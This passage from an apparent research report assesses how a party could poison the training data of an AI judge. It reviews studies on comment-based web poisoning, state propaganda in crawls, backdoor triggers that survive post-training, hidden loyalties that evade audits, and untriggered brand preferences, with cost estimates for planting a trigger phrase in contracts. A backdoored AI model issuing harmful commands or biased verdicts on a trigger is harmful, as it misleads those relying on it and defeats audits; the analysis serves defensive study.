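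Two other factors make the attack harder. First, the 3.4% includes every page with comments, even those where a stranger can't add one. The same researchers found in a separate count that only 23% of pages with comments had a form that anyone could use without an account. If the adversary can use only those pages, the inclusion probability falls to about 0.03%, and the search grows to about 820,000 pages, which is still within the paper's range. Second, moderators and spam filters would delete many comments before a crawler arrived. If they deleted nine out of ten, the adversary would have to post 63,000 comments.

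Nobody knows the true deletion rate, because the researchers only simulated the comments. Posting them on real sites could have harmed people, so the researchers tested submission on a private copy of WordPress, the software behind most of the comment pages they found. The filter figures come only from the Dolma 3 pipeline. The leading laboratories' crawlers and filters may be much stricter or laxer, and outsiders can't measure them.

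The figure of 6,300 comments is more worrying than the figure of 0.13% of Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, but this comparison overstates the threat, because somebody would have to comment on every page that has comments, about 68 million pages in a single crawl, to reach 0.13%.

In one result that favours the defender, the researchers had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but the comments did not survive filtering significantly more often. This is consistent with the filters scoring whole pages, since a short comment does little to change the score of the article above it.

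### Why advertisements failed, and what rewriting removes

Buying ads is a nearly useless way to poison training data, even though ad networks sell space on other people's pages. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million ad slots in Common Crawl, and 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. The ad network fills a slot only when a browser runs the page's scripts, which Common Crawl doesn't do.

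Some crawlers do run scripts, so the researchers reloaded 10,000 pages with one of those. Most of the ad slots now filled, but about three quarters of them showed the ad inside a separate frame whose text never became part of the page. Any text that did appear in the page itself came from the ad network's own software, not from an advertiser. The networks isolate ads for reasons unrelated to AI, but doing so also protects training data.

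A developer can also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test whether poisoned text survives this step, the researchers planted text in pages that had already passed the filters and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph. Random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, a meaningless trigger string in 6.7%, and plain claims that one company is better than another in 65.3%.

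Rewriting is therefore a good defence against some backdoors. If only 6.7% of triggers survive, the adversary needs about 94,000 comments instead of 6,300. A trigger made of ordinary words from an insurance policy might be more likely to survive paraphrasing. If the developer also trains on the original pages, the poisoned text is still in the data. Rewriting offers little protection against plain favourable claims, the kind of text Graf and colleagues later used to shift models' preferences.

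### What people have already planted

Some website owners who object to AI companies copying their pages are openly poisoning the web. They can install a crawler trap, which leads crawlers into an endless maze of generated pages, or connect to a service that feeds crawlers text and code with deliberate errors. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of these tools, starting from discussions on Reddit.

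They identified eight public addresses that people had described as serving such material. In Common Crawl's six crawls from January to June 2026, they found 564 distinct documents from three of these addresses. A trap called Nepenthes accounted for 495, a blogger's home-made trap for 55, and Poison Fountain, the best-known poisoning service, for only 14. The tools' developers run all three addresses. The crawls contained no output from the other five, in one case because the site blocked AI crawlers and in another because its pages needed scripts.

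A document in Common Crawl doesn't necessarily end up in a training set, so the researchers also searched FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset built from Common Crawl. Of the three sources, only Nepenthes had pages in the archive early enough to be included. The two crawls they searched had captured 36 of its pages, and one was in FineWeb, among more than 443 million documents. That rate is close to the 3% they expected from running archived Nepenthes pages through FineWeb's published filters. It is also close to the 4% that Graf and colleagues' figures imply for a comment already on an archived page, though the text and filters differed.

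Poison Fountain was the better test of what the filters can detect, because its output reads normally. Three people checked a sample of 322 documents by hand and found that 68% contained an invented fact, a misused function or broken logic. Zhang and colleagues then ran both Poison Fountain's text and genuine material through the filters of three well-known datasets.

| Text | Passes FineWeb's filters | Passes C4's | Passes DCLM's |
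| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

The filters removed most of the false text in two of the three cases. In one of those they removed at least as large a share of genuine documentation, and in the other about the same share. Most of the rejected Poison Fountain text failed a rule about how many words contain letters, which technical writing often breaks. For code, the published filters of another dataset, StarCoder2, passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's output and 95.0% of ordinary files from GitHub. Filtering lowered the share of Poison Fountain's code that was defective only slightly, from 66.5% to 65.2%.

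Page format mattered more than sense. With the same kind of generated nonsense on the page, a single change to the formatting moved the pass rate for FineWeb from 92% to 16%. Three published poisoning attacks also got through at nearly the same rates as clean versions of the same data. These filters check whether a page looks like good writing or good code, and an adversary's text can meet that standard while being false. (Methods that look for poison directly are a separate subject.)

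Zhang and colleagues trained no models, so their study doesn't show whether the planted text had any effect. The 14 documents from Poison Fountain are also far fewer than 250. In the table, identical text passed one set of filters about 500 times as often as another, so an evaluator shouldn't apply the 0.13% estimate for comments to a judge whose developer keeps its pipeline secret.

### The Pravda network and state media

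States have been publishing at a much larger scale than these tools. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) recounts that in 2024 the French agency VIGINUM exposed the Pravda network, a group of more than 190 websites spreading pro-Russian propaganda. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) cites an estimate that the network published 3.6 million articles in a year. A later count in Pulse Z put its output at up to 23,000 articles a day. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, warned that the network could flood language models with pro-Kremlin content, a tactic now known as LLM grooming.

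Tests of chatbots have produced very different results. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots and told Axios that the chatbots repeated the network's arguments a third of the time. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions about Kremlin narratives to four chatbots and found little evidence of grooming. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% cited Kremlin-linked sites, according to a summary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). The researchers think chatbots cite such sites when nobody else has covered the subject.

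The latest studies support that explanation. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately tested claims that mainstream media hadn't covered, and reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated them in about 70% of their answers, though Claude often added a warning. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analyses 18,263 answers about a well-covered event, the Latvian election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited sources that a hostile state owned or influenced. Most of those citations were to openly Russian state media and institutions, and just 1% were to the Pravda network. Because the share of answers citing such sources did not rise before the election, the researchers attribute it mainly to how the assistants choose sources.

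Like Germain's hot dog test, these are mostly tests of web search and reveal little about a model's weights. *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026) reports a small test in which 11 of 24 answers repeated a planted story months after fact-checkers had debunked it. This test also reveals little about the weights, because the story could have come from a search or from training.

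The best evidence about the Pravda network's presence in training data comes from DFRLab. Common Crawl held 37 pages from the network's English site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab concludes that this will almost certainly skew future models on subjects that matter to Russia. Its evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because the large open model it used for testing, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on text only up to December 2023, before most of the pages existed.

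DFRLab could test older material by giving the model the opening of an article and seeing whether it continued with the rest. The model did so for an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times in 2023. It did not continue articles from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, despite nearly 10,000 archived pages. DFRLab takes this as a sign that archived pages don't always reach a model. That may be true, but a model can learn from a page without being able to recite it, so the Doppelgänger pages may have been in the training data. Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, mostly failed to get its articles archived, because its sites load them with scripts and Common Crawl saved empty pages.

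Open state media may matter more than any covert network. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compared a large open training set with text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, roughly 41 times as many as matched Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. The state controls the newspapers, other sites repeat what they print, and crawlers collect the result, so the state didn't have to evade a filter.

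Waight and colleagues also gave an older open model, Llama 2, further pretraining on this material. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were, nearly 80% of the time, more favourable to the government than the original model's. Brief training on propaganda alone should have more effect than the same documents scattered through trillions of words, so this result is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. But commercial models show a similar pattern. When people compared the models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, they rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China in 75.3% of cases. Other differences between Chinese and English text could explain part of that gap. For evaluators, this means a judge may be biased in one language but not in another.

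Russian propagandists seem to have noticed the value of respectable-looking sources. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is manipulating global AI chatbot ecosystems with fabricated websites* (2026), leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under Western sanctions, describe a "Project 2026" to build cloned encyclopedias, fake think tanks and news sites for search engines and AI systems to absorb. The 73 files include proposals and screenshots of chats, according to beSpacific's *Russia’s Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality*, which draws on Bloomberg's report. The files are evidence of intent, and a contractor's proposals may exaggerate what it can deliver. Still, some quality classifiers give higher scores to pages that resemble Wikipedia, so a cloned encyclopedia could score well.

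Developers can exclude sites they know about. *TildeOpen LLM* describes removing the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions from the model's training data, and its developers knew of no earlier model whose developers had filtered out Russian state propaganda. But propaganda can still get in through other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles that cited the network as a source, and blocking the network's domains doesn't remove those articles. For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders labeled 2,183 search results in nine languages. A blocklist missed most of the pages supporting Russian propaganda, because many were on mainstream sites. The best language model tested did better by reading the pages themselves, but it still made many mistakes, and weaker models often confused writing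 about a claim with endorsing it.

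## Planting a hidden trigger

An adversary who has got text into the training set still needs the model to learn the intended behaviour from it. An insurer would ideally plant a backdoor triggered by its own policy wording. Whether this is realistic depends on how many poisoned documents a backdoor requires and whether it survives post-training. Very simple behaviour can require surprisingly few documents. In the experiments so far, making more useful behaviour survive post-training has taken far more text.

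### How many documents a backdoor takes

Before 2025, researchers usually assumed that an adversary needed a certain share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is a billion tokens out of a trillion. (A token here is a word or part of a word, the unit in which language models read text. It has nothing to do with the crypto tokens that UMA's voters hold.)

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model's training text was more than 20 times as long as the smallest's. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly through the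 text and ran every combination three times.

The attack aimed to make a model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce random text. The researchers gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the outputs' perplexity, which measures how hard each token is to predict. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed at every size with 100.

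The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the successful dose was

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

and its share of the largest training run was

420,000 / 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

The last column below shows how many documents each model would have needed if the share had to stay at the smallest model's level.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed at a constant share |
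| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 |

The largest model needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest. It may have needed slightly fewer, judging by charts from Anthropic, which took part in the study. The two largest models began to respond to the trigger after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest after about 150 to 250. The attacks with 100 documents may therefore have only just fallen short, and 250 is only the lowest number that worked among the three the researchers tried.

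The documents were also long, at 1,680 tokens each, or over a thousand words. Comments under an article are usually much shorter. The earlier estimate that an adversary must place about 6,300 comments to get 250 into the training data treats each comment as a full document, but nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect.

### Why the number matters more than the share

Training adjusts a model's weights slightly with each document. If the trigger is a string that nobody else uses, the clean documents never contain it, so adding more of them spaces the poisoned documents further apart but doesn't train the model to respond differently to the trigger. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

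Souly and colleagues checked this with a different behaviour, a switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original training, with between 0.1% and 5% of the examples poisoned. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, almost regardless of the percentage poisoned.

The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples in total when the researchers packed many of them into the same batch. A model adjusts its weights once per batch, and the researchers suspect that the poison has to be present in a certain number of separate adjustments. In a related test with entirely poisoned batches, about four batches of 1,024 examples were enough whether the model was a quarter, half or nearly all the way through training. That is about 4,100 examples, many more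 than 250, so the number needed depends on how the poison is spread across batches as well as on the behaviour.

Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack success rate barely changed as they varied the number of clean examples mixed with the poisoned ones from 1,000 to 100,000. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German. This attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

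For the GPT-3.5 results, they fitted a formula in which n is the size of the dataset and b is the number of poisoned examples:

attack success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^b)

b has to rise by only about a sixth to hold success at 80% while the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The formula predicts b itself less accurately. It gives 32 to 37 examples, while the experiments needed 50 to 90. This gap may exist because 0.9 is a rounded figure. The researchers also warn that other formulas would fit about as well.

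The training settings had a bigger effect than the amount of clean data. When the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model, to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. Developers of commercial models rarely publish such settings, so an evaluator can't work out a safe number of poisoned examples for a particular judge.

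Other work on fine-tuning supports the main finding. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies a different attack, which makes a model leak the private data used to fine-tune it. With 100 poisoned examples, the attack worked about as well in a dataset of 10,000 as in one of 2,500. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen its effect, but the result depended heavily on the type of clean data. When the clean data consisted only of general questions and answers, the planted behaviour, answering in German, disappeared.

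*Gaperon* (2025) provides the evidence from the largest training runs. It describes a family of open French-English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They were trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, roughly 8 to 15 times as many as the largest model in the 72-model experiment. The developers planted two harmless triggers for other researchers to study, one that switches the model into French and one that switches it into German. They trained each model on 25,600 poisoned samples per trigger, using each sample once. The triggers worked about 90% of the time in the smallest model and 99% in the largest.

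Trillions of clean tokens therefore don't wash out a backdoor. But 25,600 samples is about a hundred times 250, and the developers didn't test smaller numbers, so we don't know whether 250 would be enough at that scale. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) gives some reason not to assume that the same number is always enough. In its experiments, a model's sensitivity to poison depended on its size and changed during training. Those experiments measured how poison affects a model's performance on clean text, though, and a backdoor can work without changing that performance.

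If the trigger also appears in ordinary text, an adversary might need more poison as the training set grows, as the older view assumed. A well-known insurer's name, for example, will appear in thousands of honest pages, and a larger training set will contain more of them. Those pages teach the model other responses to the trigger. Souly and colleagues used triggers that don't occur in ordinary text, so their results don't show whether this happens.

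### How far gibberish is from a verdict

An insurer would gain nothing from a model that breaks into gibberish or German, because everybody would notice. Souly and colleagues chose these behaviours because they could measure them during pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions. They leave open whether more complex behaviour takes more documents. Anthropic points out that earlier work found it harder to plant a backdoor that produces insecure code or bypasses safety training than one that produces gibberish.

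Anthropic also argues that the result helps defenders more than attackers, because the hard part for an attacker was always getting text into the training data. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could simply make the page longer. This argument is fair for a site the attacker owns but weaker for comments on other people's sites, where the attacker has to post each comment and 250 take much less work than 5,400.

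The bigger limitation is that the 72 models never went through post-training. Any model used as a judge will have, and the extra training could erase a backdoor.

### Early evidence on survival

*Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), is the best-known work on whether backdoors survive safety training. They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to write insecure code or a hostile phrase when a trigger appeared, then gave them standard safety training. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, the backdoors survived, especially in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Of the defences Hubinger and colleagues tried, training on examples of good answers worked best, particularly on smaller models.

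Hubinger's team planted the backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, as Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. An employee of the developer might be able to do that, but not an outsider who can only post on the web. People often cite the Hubinger study as proof that post-training can't remove poison, but it didn't test poison planted during pretraining.

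Zhang and colleagues therefore planted their poison in pretraining. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots by training them first on good answers and then on pairs of answers in which one was better. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. One made the models respond with gibberish to up to 100% of prompts when a trigger was present. Another made them repeat confidential instructions, and the third, which needed no trigger, changed which products and facts they favoured.

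The fourth attack was supposed to make the models answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Post-training overwrote it, and the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones. However, they often responded to the trigger with incoherent text, so some trace of the backdoor remained. The researchers suggest that the models may not have been capable enough to learn the full behaviour. If so, a more capable model might retain it.

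They tested lower poisoning rates only for the gibberish attack, which still clearly survived post-training at 0.001%. That rate amounts to 1 million poisoned tokens, about 2.4 times the 420,000 in the 250-document experiment. So a small amount of poisoned data can survive post-training when the behaviour it teaches is crude enough.

Souly and colleagues also ran a small test of whether a backdoor survives further training, but reported that theirs did not. They took models with the German backdoor and trained them to answer in English even when the question was in German. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples were enough to cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and in Pythia, 2,000 examples cut it almost to zero. Later papers sometimes cite this study as evidence of the opposite, that backdoors survive post-training.

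The defender had an advantage in this test, because the corrective examples targeted exactly the behaviour that the backdoor produced. A developer who doesn't know that a judge favours one insurer has no reason to write examples about that insurer. Further pretraining on clean data, which didn't target any particular behaviour, weakened the German backdoor only slowly.

### A backdoor that survived the whole process

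Hu, Hu and colleagues published the most complete test so far, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, in October 2026. They trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing computer commands. This post-training consisted of more than 140,000 examples of good answers, about 9,400 pairs of better and worse answers about safety, and practice on 200 tasks with a program checking the results.

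The planted behaviour was to issue one particular harmful command. The researchers compared two kinds of trigger: a rare string of characters that doesn't occur in normal text, and an ordinary-looking file path that included a certain company's name. They gave each model about 1,000 prompts and let it try each one 32 times. Their headline figure counts a prompt as a success if any of the 32 attempts produced the command. They also report the share of single attempts that did. These are the results after all post-training, with 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, averaged over three training runs:

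| Model size | Ordinary trigger, any of 32 | Ordinary trigger, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, single attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The headline figure is appropriate for an agent that will meet the trigger many times, since one harmful command can be enough to cause damage. A judge normally rules once per case, so the single-attempt figure is more appropriate. For the largest model, that figure is 50.9% instead of 92.7% with the ordinary trigger, and 1.8% instead of 10.5% with the rare string.

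The rare string also worked on only a tenth of prompts, and on those it succeeded in about one attempt in six. A platform could probably block many of these successes by running each case several times and taking the majority ruling, but this would do little against the ordinary trigger.

Post-training did almost nothing to remove the backdoor. In the largest model with the ordinary trigger, the any-of-32 figure was only 30.2% after pretraining because the model hadn't yet learned to act as an agent. It rose to 92.0% after training on good answers and stayed there through the other two stages. An evaluator who tests only the pretrained model could therefore badly underestimate the risk.

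Ordinary performance did not reveal the backdoor either. The poisoned models matched unpoisoned ones on general benchmarks and command-line tasks. On prompts without a trigger, they issued the harmful command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and unpoisoned models never issued it.

The attack did not reliably come close to 92.7%. For the middle-sized model, three runs with the same setup gave results from 24% to 84%. When Hu and colleagues wrote the poisoned text a second way, the largest model's results fell to 3.2% for the ordinary trigger and zero for the rare string. An adversary on the open web gets one try per model and can't test the attack beforehand on the developer's training run.

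The ordinary trigger in the table was far more effective than the rare one, but differences between the tasks could explain much of the gap. The ordinary trigger appeared in requests to set up software, where a command like the planted one is a plausible reply. The rare string appeared beside unrelated tasks, such as checking files and logs, where the command made no sense.

A related problem is that the control prompts, which had no trigger, were all tasks of other kinds. Hu and colleagues don't report giving the poisoned models the same setup requests with a different company's name in the path. The models responded equally well to file paths that had never appeared in the poisoned text, so they hadn't just memorised particular paths. But they may have learned to respond partly to setup requests in general, rather than only to the name. This difference matters for a judge, because an insurer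 would gain much less from a bias toward whichever party is the insurer than from a bias toward its own name. A party-swap test would distinguish the two biases.

### What happened with less poison

A rate of 0.1% sounds small, but

0.1% × 100 billion = 100 million tokens

which is about 240 times the text in the 250-document experiment. Hu and colleagues therefore repeated the rare-string attack on the largest model with less poison. Their documents averaged about 200 tokens, so the 0.1% rate corresponds to roughly 500,000 documents. Each row is a single training run.

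| Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Any of 32 attempts | Single attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The backdoor did survive at the lowest rate, as the paper emphasises, since the model never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger. But the trigger rarely worked. It produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts on about 14 prompts in 1,000 (1.4%), and in about one of every 1,400 individual attempts. The lowest rate did better than the middle one by only about six prompts, which the researchers put down to chance.

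They also tried 250 documents in five combinations of model size and trigger, including the largest model with the ordinary trigger, and the backdoor never appeared after post-training. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier 250-document result, because the experiments differ in three ways. A specific command is harder to learn than gibberish, these models went through post-training, and 250 of these short documents contain only about 50,000 tokens, an eighth as many as in the earlier experiment. The run with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, is closer to that experiment in the amount of text.

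We can't tell from the lower-rate runs whether survival depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the middle-sized model reached 20.8% and the largest 0.8%. The middle-sized model was trained on 40 billion tokens and the largest on 100 billion, so the share may have mattered. But the middle-sized model averaged 4.0% with ten times as many poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens. Results vary too much between runs for single runs to separate the two explanations.

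If a trigger needs a fixed number of documents to survive, 500,000 might be enough for a model of any size. If it needs a fixed share, such as 0.1%, a frontier model trained on 10 trillion tokens would require 10 billion tokens, or 50 million documents of this length. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because success rose with size in every configuration they tried. Their worry is reasonable, but their largest model is tiny by commercial standards, and they didn't test the later pretraining phase in which many developers now concentrate on high-quality text.

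### What this means for an AI judge

No published experiment appears to have planted a biased verdict in a frontier model through its pretraining data. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) came closest, but it used fine-tuning to give open models a hidden loyalty to a named politician, and the loyalty took far longer to learn than a fixed trigger. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes it as unclear whether poisoned pretraining data can create sophisticated loyalties, because they may require more precise changes than an outsider can make this way.

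Separate studies give some support for the parts of such an attack. Graf and colleagues estimated the inclusion probability, Souly and colleagues planted a trigger with few documents, and Hu and colleagues used many documents to plant one that survived post-training. But nobody has combined these parts in one experiment, and the success rates come from different models and behaviours, so multiplying them would be meaningless. Matsuoka applies the same caution to AI agents in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), and found no public record up to August 5, 2026 of a complete attack in which a dormant implant led to coordinated destruction. The lack of known cases is less reassuring for a judge, because a few extra wins for one party would go unnoticed.

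In some respects, a verdict should be easier to plant than a harmful command. Hu and colleagues limit their conclusions to behaviour that amounts to repeating a fixed string, and many judges on betting platforms have an even simpler output, only "yes" or "no". Either answer is also plausible in a close case, as the planted command was in the setup requests. A judge that has to give reasons must also make the evidence seem to support the planted verdict. Requiring reasons might therefore make a backdoor harder to plant or easier to spot, but a capable model may be good at finding reasons for either side.

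A party's name could serve as the trigger because it appears in every one of the party's cases. But it also appears in honest text, which may weaken the link, whereas the company's name in the file paths was in an unusual setting. A stock phrase from the party's own contracts could work better. If nobody else uses the phrase, it resembles the rare strings in the experiments, and the party can put it in every contract without arousing suspicion. Exchanging the parties' names would not reveal this kind of backdoor, because the phrase stays in the file. The evaluator would also have to reword the contract's standard language without changing its meaning and see whether the ruling changes.

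We can express the current figures in money using the insurer with 20,000 disputes a year, worth $3,000 each. Suppose, generously, that a biased verdict is as easy to plant as Hu's command and that the insurer would normally lose half its disputes.

- With 500,000 documents and the single-attempt rate for the ordinary trigger, the insurer would win about 25 percentage points more of its cases, worth roughly $15 million a year. At the survival rate for comments estimated earlier, it would have to place about 12.6 million comments, which at $1 each would cost $12.6 million. That is nearly a fifth of the pages with comments in a whole Common Crawl release, and even a crude audit would notice such a jump in the insurer's win rate.
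- With 2,500 documents and the rate for the rare string, it would need about 63,000 comments, costing $63,000. The preference shift would be about 0.035 points, worth $21,000 a year. Nobody would notice it, but the insurer would need three years to recover its money, and developers may replace the judge before then.

A cheaper method could quickly lower these sums. In Hu's experiment, the wording of the poisoned text alone made the difference between 3.2% and 92.7%, so one improvement in technique can matter more than a tenfold increase in the budget. An evaluator shouldn't rely on today's cost to protect disputes that a judge will decide years from now.

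An arbitration body may have a defence that the model's developer lacks, because it can fine-tune the judge on its archive of past cases. In the test by Souly and colleagues, 100 to 2,000 corrective examples removed most of a backdoor because they dealt with the planted behaviour directly. A developer can't write such examples without knowing the trigger. But the body's archive probably already contains the insurer's policies, including their stock phrases, and the rulings that human arbitrators made on the merits. Fine-tuning on those cases would expose the judge to the trigger many times alongside honest outcomes, without anyone having to identify it. Nobody seems to have tested this on a judge, and it would help only if the archive is sound, since a party that supplies the old cases could poison those instead.

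## Tilting a model toward one party without a trigger

An insurer could spread text without a trigger that praises the company. If a model learned a general preference from that text, it might favor the insurer in every case that names the company. The insurer wouldn't have to put a special phrase in its contracts or guess how the judge's instructions will be worded.

A general preference is easier to counteract and easier to notice than a backdoor. Many people write about insurers, including customers whose claims were refused, so other training examples may contradict the preference, whereas none would contradict a trigger that nobody else uses. Anyone who asks the model to compare two insurers may notice the preference, as may an evaluator who runs party-swap tests, though detecting a shift of two points takes thousands of cases.

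### From product comparisons to planted comments

Zhang and colleagues devised the basic experiment in 2024, alongside their gibberish backdoor. They chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons, such as which of two mountains is taller. They picked one option in each pair as the target, and for the factual comparisons this was always the wrong answer. They made 0.1% of the pretraining text favour the targets, and tested the models on questions held back from training. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the target than to one favouring the alternative.

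The bias survived post-training for both products and facts, and it could also affect the text a model generated. When asked whether Texas is larger than California, the 7-billion-parameter model answered no and understated Texas's area by more than half.

Those poisoned documents looked like chatbot transcripts, which a developer could filter out. Graf and colleagues tried plainer text and much smaller doses. They reused three of the pairs, favouring Boeing over Airbus, Citroen over Renault and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers, used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. They trained models of five sizes on about 40 tokens per parameter, or 52 billion tokens for the largest. They then instruction-tuned the models, which means training them on examples of good answers, using data with no poison.

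Their score is how often a model finds an answer favouring the target likelier than the same answer with the two names exchanged. Clean models scored between 51% and 57%, close to a coin flip. This table gives the preference shift, in percentage points, for poison in the transcript format at three poison rates:

| Model size | Pretrained, 0.001% | Pretrained, 0.01% | Pretrained, 0.1% | Tuned, 0.001% | Tuned, 0.01% | Tuned, 0.1% |
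| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

In the largest model, a shift of 11 to 19 points after pretraining shrank to 2 or 3 points after instruction tuning. Using a hundred times as much poisoned data barely changed the remaining shift.

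Graf and colleagues report that the share of the shift that survived tuning fell with model size, from about 40% in the smallest model to under 15% in the two largest, but this holds only at the highest poison rate. At the two lower rates, the largest model kept 18% and 21% of the shift, and at every rate it kept a larger share than the 709-million-parameter model. At the lowest rate, the number of points left after tuning had no clear trend with size.

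The tuned figures are also small enough to be noise. Each score comes from 20 test questions per pair, so 2.3 points corresponds to one or two questions out of 60, and the paper gives no error bars. All three tuned figures for the largest model are positive, but they share one clean baseline, which at 51.3% was the lowest of the five. If that baseline was low by chance, it inflated all three. When the poison had no labels marking question and answer, the shift in the largest model after tuning was −0.3 points. These results suggest that instruction tuning removed most of the preference, but they don't show that two or three points reliably remain.

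### Why size seems to work in opposite directions

Hu and colleagues found that their triggered command survived post-training better in larger models, while Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of an untriggered preference. Nobody has properly tested any of the several possible explanations.

Post-training may leave a backdoor intact because clean examples don't contain the trigger. Those examples include plenty of ordinary questions and advice, though, which could weaken a general preference. Larger models may also learn more from the same examples. Testing this would require varying the number of comparisons in the post-training data.

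The planted behaviours also differ. Post-training helped Hu's attack by teaching the model to act as an agent, and larger models probably learned that skill better. Favouring one name over another needs no new skill, so post-training added nothing.

Part of the drop may come from how Graf and colleagues measured it. They tested each pretrained model in the same format as its poison, but tested the tuned models in a chat format. A preference tied to the original format would seem to vanish even if it was still in the weights. They also compared three poison formats, but the results conflict across model sizes. In the largest model, about two points of the preference remained with the two formats that had labels, and none remained with the one that didn't. In the smallest model, the most remained with the format without labels.

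Later training may also introduce new preferences. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, followed brand preferences through three open training pipelines. Instruction tuning moved the models' picks by only four to six points, and not always in the same direction. The next stage, preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better, moved them by 11 to 24 points. Yet the data for that stage hardly mentioned brands. In one model's 260,000 pairs, the better answer named the brand that models came to favour only three times.

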